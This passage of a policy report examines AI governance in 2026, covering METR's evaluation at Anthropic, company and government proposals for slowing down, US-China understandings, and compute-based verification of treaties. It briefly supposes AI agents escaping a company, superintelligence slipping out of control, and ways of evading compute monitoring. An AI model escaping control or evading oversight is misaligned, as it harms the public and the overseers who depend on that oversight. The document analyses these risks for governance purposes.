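The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and the finding was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. However, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Readers therefore cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

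Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the promise but found that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. This is a commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off. A developer with nothing to hide about safety still has training methods that a rival would want to see. A neutral evaluator bound to secrecy reduces the risk of leaks, as the X-ray sensor did at the Soviet missile factory, but a company that invites its evaluators can also restrict them.

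Evaluators could settle some of the doubts about Anthropic's other promises by confirming when pretraining starts, or by checking the logs to see whether anyone used a new model for forbidden research during the 14 days. But evaluators do not restrain anyone by themselves, as Infobae pointed out in September, because a developer can be watched without slowing down.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for building a technology he considers dangerous rests on what he calls the Race to the Top. He argues that if one company builds carefully and still succeeds, others will have to copy its precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in it.

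This mechanism can work even on rivals without a conscience, as long as they want to hire good engineers. There is some evidence that it works. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman answered the September essay by promising that OpenAI would have its own evaluators with employee-level access, and a voluntary White House accord later recommended similar steps. Looser practices also spread, as when first OpenAI and then Anthropic made their safeguards depend on what rivals did. Companies seem most likely to copy precautions that require little sacrifice.

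Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races, one for safety and one for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. If the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, winning the safety race does little to make up for accelerating the other. Amodei claims that the total risk is lower than it would be if Anthropic did not exist, but nobody has a way to test this counterfactual.

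### Law or an agreement among companies

Amodei no longer relies on imitation alone. His November essay says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and it proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Companies would have to assess risks before training or using a new frontier model internally, as well as before releasing it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
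- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit companies, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

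The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Suppose the first model takes 120 days to build, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take about 240 days. If developers had to wait 60 days before using each new model to build its successor, the total would rise to about 780 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would be about 366 days. These figures are illustrative and assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. In practice, researchers could continue with the older model, so the real delay would be shorter.

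In October, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic was promoting a more modest draft bill in Washington. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas the November essay would let states go further than federal law in most areas. Soon after the draft leaked, Anthropic said it would change that part. The difference between the draft and the essay is a reason to judge the company by the bills it supports.

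Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The proposal aims to keep people in control of AI, whereas in 2017 Brockman had wanted a structure that would stop any one founder from controlling AGI.

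They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually follow in a passage probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*]

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would score lower. Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for an agreement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

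The proposals differ mainly over who decides. Amodei would give the authorities power to block a model. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on standards, but they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In this report's terms, OpenAI has proposed a norm and Anthropic has proposed an institution, though neither is binding yet.

### Self-interest and inadequacy

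Some critics think the calls for restraint are a business strategy. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to capture regulators. Tech Trenches makes the same argument about costs, saying that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford evaluators and a waiting period, but a smaller one trying to reach the frontier would struggle to. According to The Executive Brief, the AI researcher Gary Marcus dismissed Anthropic's June call for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down as "cost-free" rhetoric timed for the share sale.

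Albergotti replied that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the disagreement about the technology was real. The Pentagon dispute supports him, since a company concerned only with profit would probably have accepted the government's terms. But Amodei may believe what he says about the danger and still favour the remedies that suit his company.

Other critics accept Amodei's sincerity but think the steps are far too small. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone, and doubts that Anthropic would recognise when to stop. The promise to stop is weak because it depends on the future judgement of people who will by then have even more to lose by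 stopping. Sutskever and Brockman raised the same problem with Musk in 2017.

Even a sincere company may be unable to slow down for long by itself. Martin describes the developers' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complains that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Developers sometimes hold back anyway, as they did in 2026, but those pauses lasted only weeks or months, and the companies alone decided when to end them.

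## Governments, AI agreements and verification

Governments could make decisions about pausing instead of leaving them to AI companies. But by December 2026, they had made many statements about AI and few binding commitments.

### What Washington has promised at home

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This was his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). In the same post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

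Trump's claim resembles the character account but appeals to strength and intelligence, which are not moral virtues. A strong and intelligent president may race more effectively instead of showing restraint. Those qualities also offer no protection once that president leaves office. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight, and issued a fuller order of his own only in June 2026, more than 16 months later. Biden's order had required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the usual unit for training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model). An executive order is binding while it is in force, but the next president can revoke it without Congress.

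On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism and might anger the president, but it would not be fined.

European law is stricter. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can fine those that don't. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that the Act draws on product-safety law, whereas many proposals for international control copy nuclear institutions. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and it cannot bind the US or Chinese government.

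By November Trump sounded more willing to regulate. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that he announced "joint guardrails" with China's leader, Xi Jinping. He also said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Politics is a more likely explanation for this shift than his character, which can hardly have changed in two months. AP had described AI as a liability for him before the November elections, and he had just met Xi, whose country is the only one he considers a serious competitor.

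### What Washington and Beijing have promised each other

In late September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their written accounts, which nearly match, although only the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

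These commitments are easy to keep because they require little more than talk. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect the American government, and an early warning could help show that it was not responsible. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so a warning would need evidence to be convincing. Exchanging test methods could also be difficult. Hatz describes research on nuclear safety in which Jeffrey Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

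Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, if Bessent's account is right. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports him saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, in the same interview, he said the agreement meant "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is narrower, because it would allow a drone to choose and attack a single truck by itself, which the first would forbid.

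VOA reports that no written statement after the talks contains the understanding. In a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin put their sentence about nuclear war into a joint declaration, so they could agree on a text when they wanted one.

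Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. It required little sacrifice, because neither military was likely to want a machine to make that decision. The 2026 understanding would require much more if it covered every military decision, but it is easier to deny or reinterpret and, like the 2024 promise, came with no way to verify compliance.

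Even an honest commander could comply in form only. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has three seconds to approve a target is "involved" in the decision but hardly controls it. Frudd notes that Congress has not passed two bills, introduced in June by Senator Mark Kelly, that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

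### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. Countries have discussed restrictions on these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states backed negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to draft a new protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

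The Convention's members settled for less when they met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The members replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected to it. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The American government resisted a treaty in the same week that its president reportedly agreed with Xi on human involvement. The interest account explains this well, since an unwritten understanding leaves the armed forces free to decide what it means. It is also a reason for caution about the 163 supporters, many of which probably have no such weapons to give up.

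A binding protocol would still be hard to enforce. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. A drone that needs a pilot's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement after an inspection.

### A reference agreement, step by step

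The article in War on the Rocks that recounts the 1963 dispute over inspections also sets out a test case for AI. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and prohibit undeclared ones. The agreement would give warning but would not limit what either country could build. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Other countries that host the chips would have to cooperate.

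Declarations alone cannot expose a cheat who stays silent, but they give inspectors a statement to check and reveal when a large new model is coming. They don't cover training runs below the threshold, and better algorithms let a developer do more with less computation. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every *h* years, a developer who needs *C* operations today will need *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* years. Suppose *h* is one year and the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, as in Biden's order. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a developer could reach it without declaring anything. The two governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more ordinary commercial work. The governments would also miss gains made after training, such as those from letting a finished model work longer on each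 problem.

Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power consumption. If a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which satellites and electricity records would probably reveal. A cheat could spread the run over a year, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts. If algorithms improved for two years at the rate assumed above, the year-long run would need only 2,000 chips and less than three megawatts, and many ordinary data centres are at least that large.

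Monitors watching a building from outside also cannot see what its chips are doing. The same cluster may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency. Monitors might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are, but not whether anyone had trained a forbidden model.

Chips could supply some of the missing information. In principle, a chip can produce a cryptographic record of its use, known as an attestation, without disclosing the model or the training process. Inspectors could use these records to detect a large training run hidden among civilian work, and the records would reveal less than a visit would. Over time, though, even total usage could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A cheat could also split a run among several companies or countries so that no single record crossed the threshold.

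Attestation also misses chips outside the scheme, including smuggled ones and any that China makes for itself and does not declare. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, while it tried to build its own supply. American export controls may therefore make verification harder in one respect, because if China depended on American chips, it would be easier to monitor through them, though it would also have more computing power.

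Even a perfect record of computation would not show what a model can do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method exists for detecting a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out how models produce their answers, but their methods are not yet mature enough to settle a dispute between governments.

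Inspectors would visit when other evidence pointed to a breach, and could find undeclared chips or altered hardware. They would also see the most secrets, including how a laboratory organises its training and which facilities do military work. But they could not visit a site they did not know about. Inspectors found Iran's nuclear violations only after an Iranian opposition group publicly exposed the secret programme in 2002, according to Wasil and colleagues. Insiders might be just as important in AI. Hatz cites Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies defeated the security of the American atomic bomb project. Giving engineers a safe way to report a secret training run might therefore help more than adding another sensor.

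Detection must also come before training is complete. If chips reported every 30 days and the secretariat needed 60 days to investigate, it might confirm a breach on day 90 of a 100-day training run. Once training is complete, a state can copy the model to other computers, and inspectors could never be sure of finding every copy.

### When better monitoring causes new problems

War on the Rocks argues that in AI, an improvement on one verification problem can worsen another. Software that detects a secret training run can also combine data on power use, satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate a rival's development schedule. The rival then has a reason to disclose less. If it does, more doubt remains about its compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. AI could also help a party to the agreement hide its violations.

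In the two-state game used earlier, this could prevent a deal only if better software helped spies more than inspectors. A deal needed a detection rate *d* of at least 1/3 but no more than 2/*k*, where *k* is the harm from exposed secrets for each unit of detection. If better software raised *k* from 4 to 7, the highest *d* the states could tolerate would fall from 0.5 to 0.29, below the required 1/3, so a deal would no longer be possible. If software improved detection and spying in the same proportion, *k* would not change, and the states could hand over less data for the same assurance.

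That could happen after the agreement is in force, because a rival can keep the data and analyse it later with better software. The article proposes what it calls filterability, which means that monitors could extract the evidence of compliance without the secrets around it. The inspected state could also check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar by measuring only part of each missile. War on the Rocks concedes that whether this would work for AI against a determined government is still conjecture.

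### AI beside nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

| | Visibility | Who can make it | Civilian value | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | High for reactors and most enrichment plants, low for work on weapon design | Governments with a large industrial base | Power and medicine, mostly at separate sites | Years to build a first bomb |
| Chemical | High for large stockpiles, lower for factories | Most industrial states, and some armed groups on a small scale | Very large chemical industry | Slow change in the main agents |
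| Biological | Low, since a small laboratory may be enough | Many states, and perhaps small groups | Medicine, vaccines and food | Organisms multiply quickly, and methods are improving |
| Frontier AI | High for the largest data centres, low for their purpose and for copies of a model | A few companies at the frontier, with others following | Use across most of the economy | New models every few months |

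*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, concludes that AI compares badly with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on every dimension that made their control possible, including verification, civilian use and barriers to entry. Its main evidence that competition overwhelms good intentions is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

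That conclusion is too sweeping. Drones are cheap, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Biological weapons are also a poor example of successful control, given the Soviet programme. Chemical weapons are a more encouraging comparison, because inspectors verified the destruction of every declared stockpile even though the civilian chemical industry is enormous.

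A frontier training run, like a chemical arsenal, is large and industrial, so inspectors have something to look for. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, much as they could grow more bacteria from a culture. This suggests that governments would have to act before or during training.

The speed of AI development is a serious problem for treaties. Negotiators took nine years to agree on START, and AI companies now release new models every few months. An agreement would need a technical body with authority to change the threshold without a new treaty. Wasil and colleagues also recommend expert staff who can follow new developments. The body would need to decide quickly. The commissions that handled disputes under the START treaties worked by consensus, so either party could block a decision.

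Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think this makes arms control harder, because companies may give too little weight to national interests. But a government can license, fine or close a company. If the American and Chinese governments wanted an agreement, the number of companies would probably be a smaller obstacle than the number of countries that could host the chips.

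### Whether rivals would prefer restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence would be a mistake even if, as some supporters of racing claim, it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was complete. A system able to overpower any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

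In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government concerned only with its own survival regards both outcomes as equally bad, so it builds because that risk is lower. If verification inspections reduced the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5%, the same self-interested government would hold back.

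Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for the Stag Hunt. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone should get 2, and one that holds back alone should get 0. (Their table reverses these two values, which would make restraint better whatever the rival did, but their argument requires them in this order.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint brings 10*p* on average and racing brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so a state should hold back if *p* is at least 1/9.

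This result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, the states would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma and would race. A larger prize also makes inspection harder. In the inspection game, where undetected cheating was worth 4, inspectors needed to catch a third of cheats. If it were worth *W*, they would need to catch more than (*W* − 3)/(*W* − 1) of them, which is 90% when *W* is 21. None of the monitoring steps described above can guarantee that rate. War on the Rocks similarly warns that the leader in the race would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected a lasting monopoly.

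The danger of losing control lowers the value of winning. Suppose winning is worth 21 if the winner keeps control and −20 if the winner loses it, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average is 0.5, well below the 3 from restraint, so a leader who believed those odds would not cheat even without inspectors. Leaders' beliefs about the technology may therefore matter more than their scruples. Trump said in September that the warnings about AI were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In November Bessent said the United States must stay ahead. Neither statement suggests that the US government believes it is in a trust dilemma.

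Katzke and Futerman agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian uses are too entangled. But they expect a superintelligence project to be distinguishable by its size, and they suggest keeping it away from computers that run military AI so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. They acknowledge that distributed training or much better algorithms could make such a project harder to distinguish. They may also underestimate how closely it would resemble commercial training of the next model.

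Some strategists think fear could produce restraint without an agreement. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which any state that tried to dominate AI would face sabotage by its rivals. This is a version of the interest account, since deterrence is supposed to work whoever governs. But a state cannot sabotage a project it has not found, so deterrence also requires monitoring. Mistakes would be more dangerous than under a treaty, because a state would respond to a suspicious data centre by attacking it instead of requesting access.

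### The claim that China would cheat

American opponents of an agreement often say that China would sign it and then cheat. House Speaker Mike Johnson instead warned in September that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI. He was objecting to unilateral restraint, so an agreement that also bound China would partly answer his objection.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that a government can sign a ban and violate it on an enormous scale. This is a strong argument against an AI agreement without verification, but a weaker one against an agreement with verification. The reference agreement already assumes that either side might cheat, so China's honesty matters less than whether it could hide a training run large enough to matter until the run was finished. At present the largest runs would be hard to hide, but hiding them will become easier if algorithms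 improve and China produces more of its own chips.

Chinese officials have reason to doubt American promises too. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors confirmed that Iran at first continued to comply. Iran later reduced its compliance. Beijing might fear that an American president would learn what he could from inspections and then withdraw from an AI agreement.

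China may also refuse to sign. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals are unlikely to see any plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise a similar objection to Bessent's insistence that America stay ahead and to the further chip restrictions his government imposed on 16 November. Wasil and colleagues note that the nuclear and chemical agencies encourage states to join by helping them with peaceful uses of the technology. For China, the equivalent might be access to chips whose use others could verify.

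### Leaders who change and motives nobody can see

A few people, chiefly two heads of state, their advisers and the heads of a few companies, decide how fast the most advanced AI develops. Byman and Pollack expect individuals to matter most in such conditions, so leaders' character should have a good chance of explaining restraint here. Biden's reporting rule and its cancellation show how much difference a change of president can make, though the cancellation may reflect the two presidents' different views on regulation rather than a difference in virtue.

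The ease of that reversal also shows the weakness of relying on leaders. Biden's rule lasted less than 15 months. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his understanding with Xi has no text for his successor to follow or renounce. A treaty could also fail, as the Iran agreement did, but a withdrawal would at least be visible.

A rival also has to judge motives from conduct that fits several explanations. A Chinese official who followed Trump's remarks between September and November could conclude that he opposed regulation, that he wanted a moderate amount of it, or that he would say whatever suited the occasion. Americans disagree about each other's motives too. When Altman and Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told them to stop pretending that their motives were "purely altruistic" and pointed to their companies' legal liability.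 Foreign governments are unlikely to rely on AI leaders' sincerity for their security if someone that close to the industry doubts it.

Character would matter more if someone built a superintelligence that no institution could restrain. Katzke and Futerman argue that democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of the few who controlled it, which they consider a reason not to race. A defender of the character account could argue for choosing those few very carefully, but that would require recognising good character in advance. OpenAI's directors and staff could not agree about Altman even after working with him for years.
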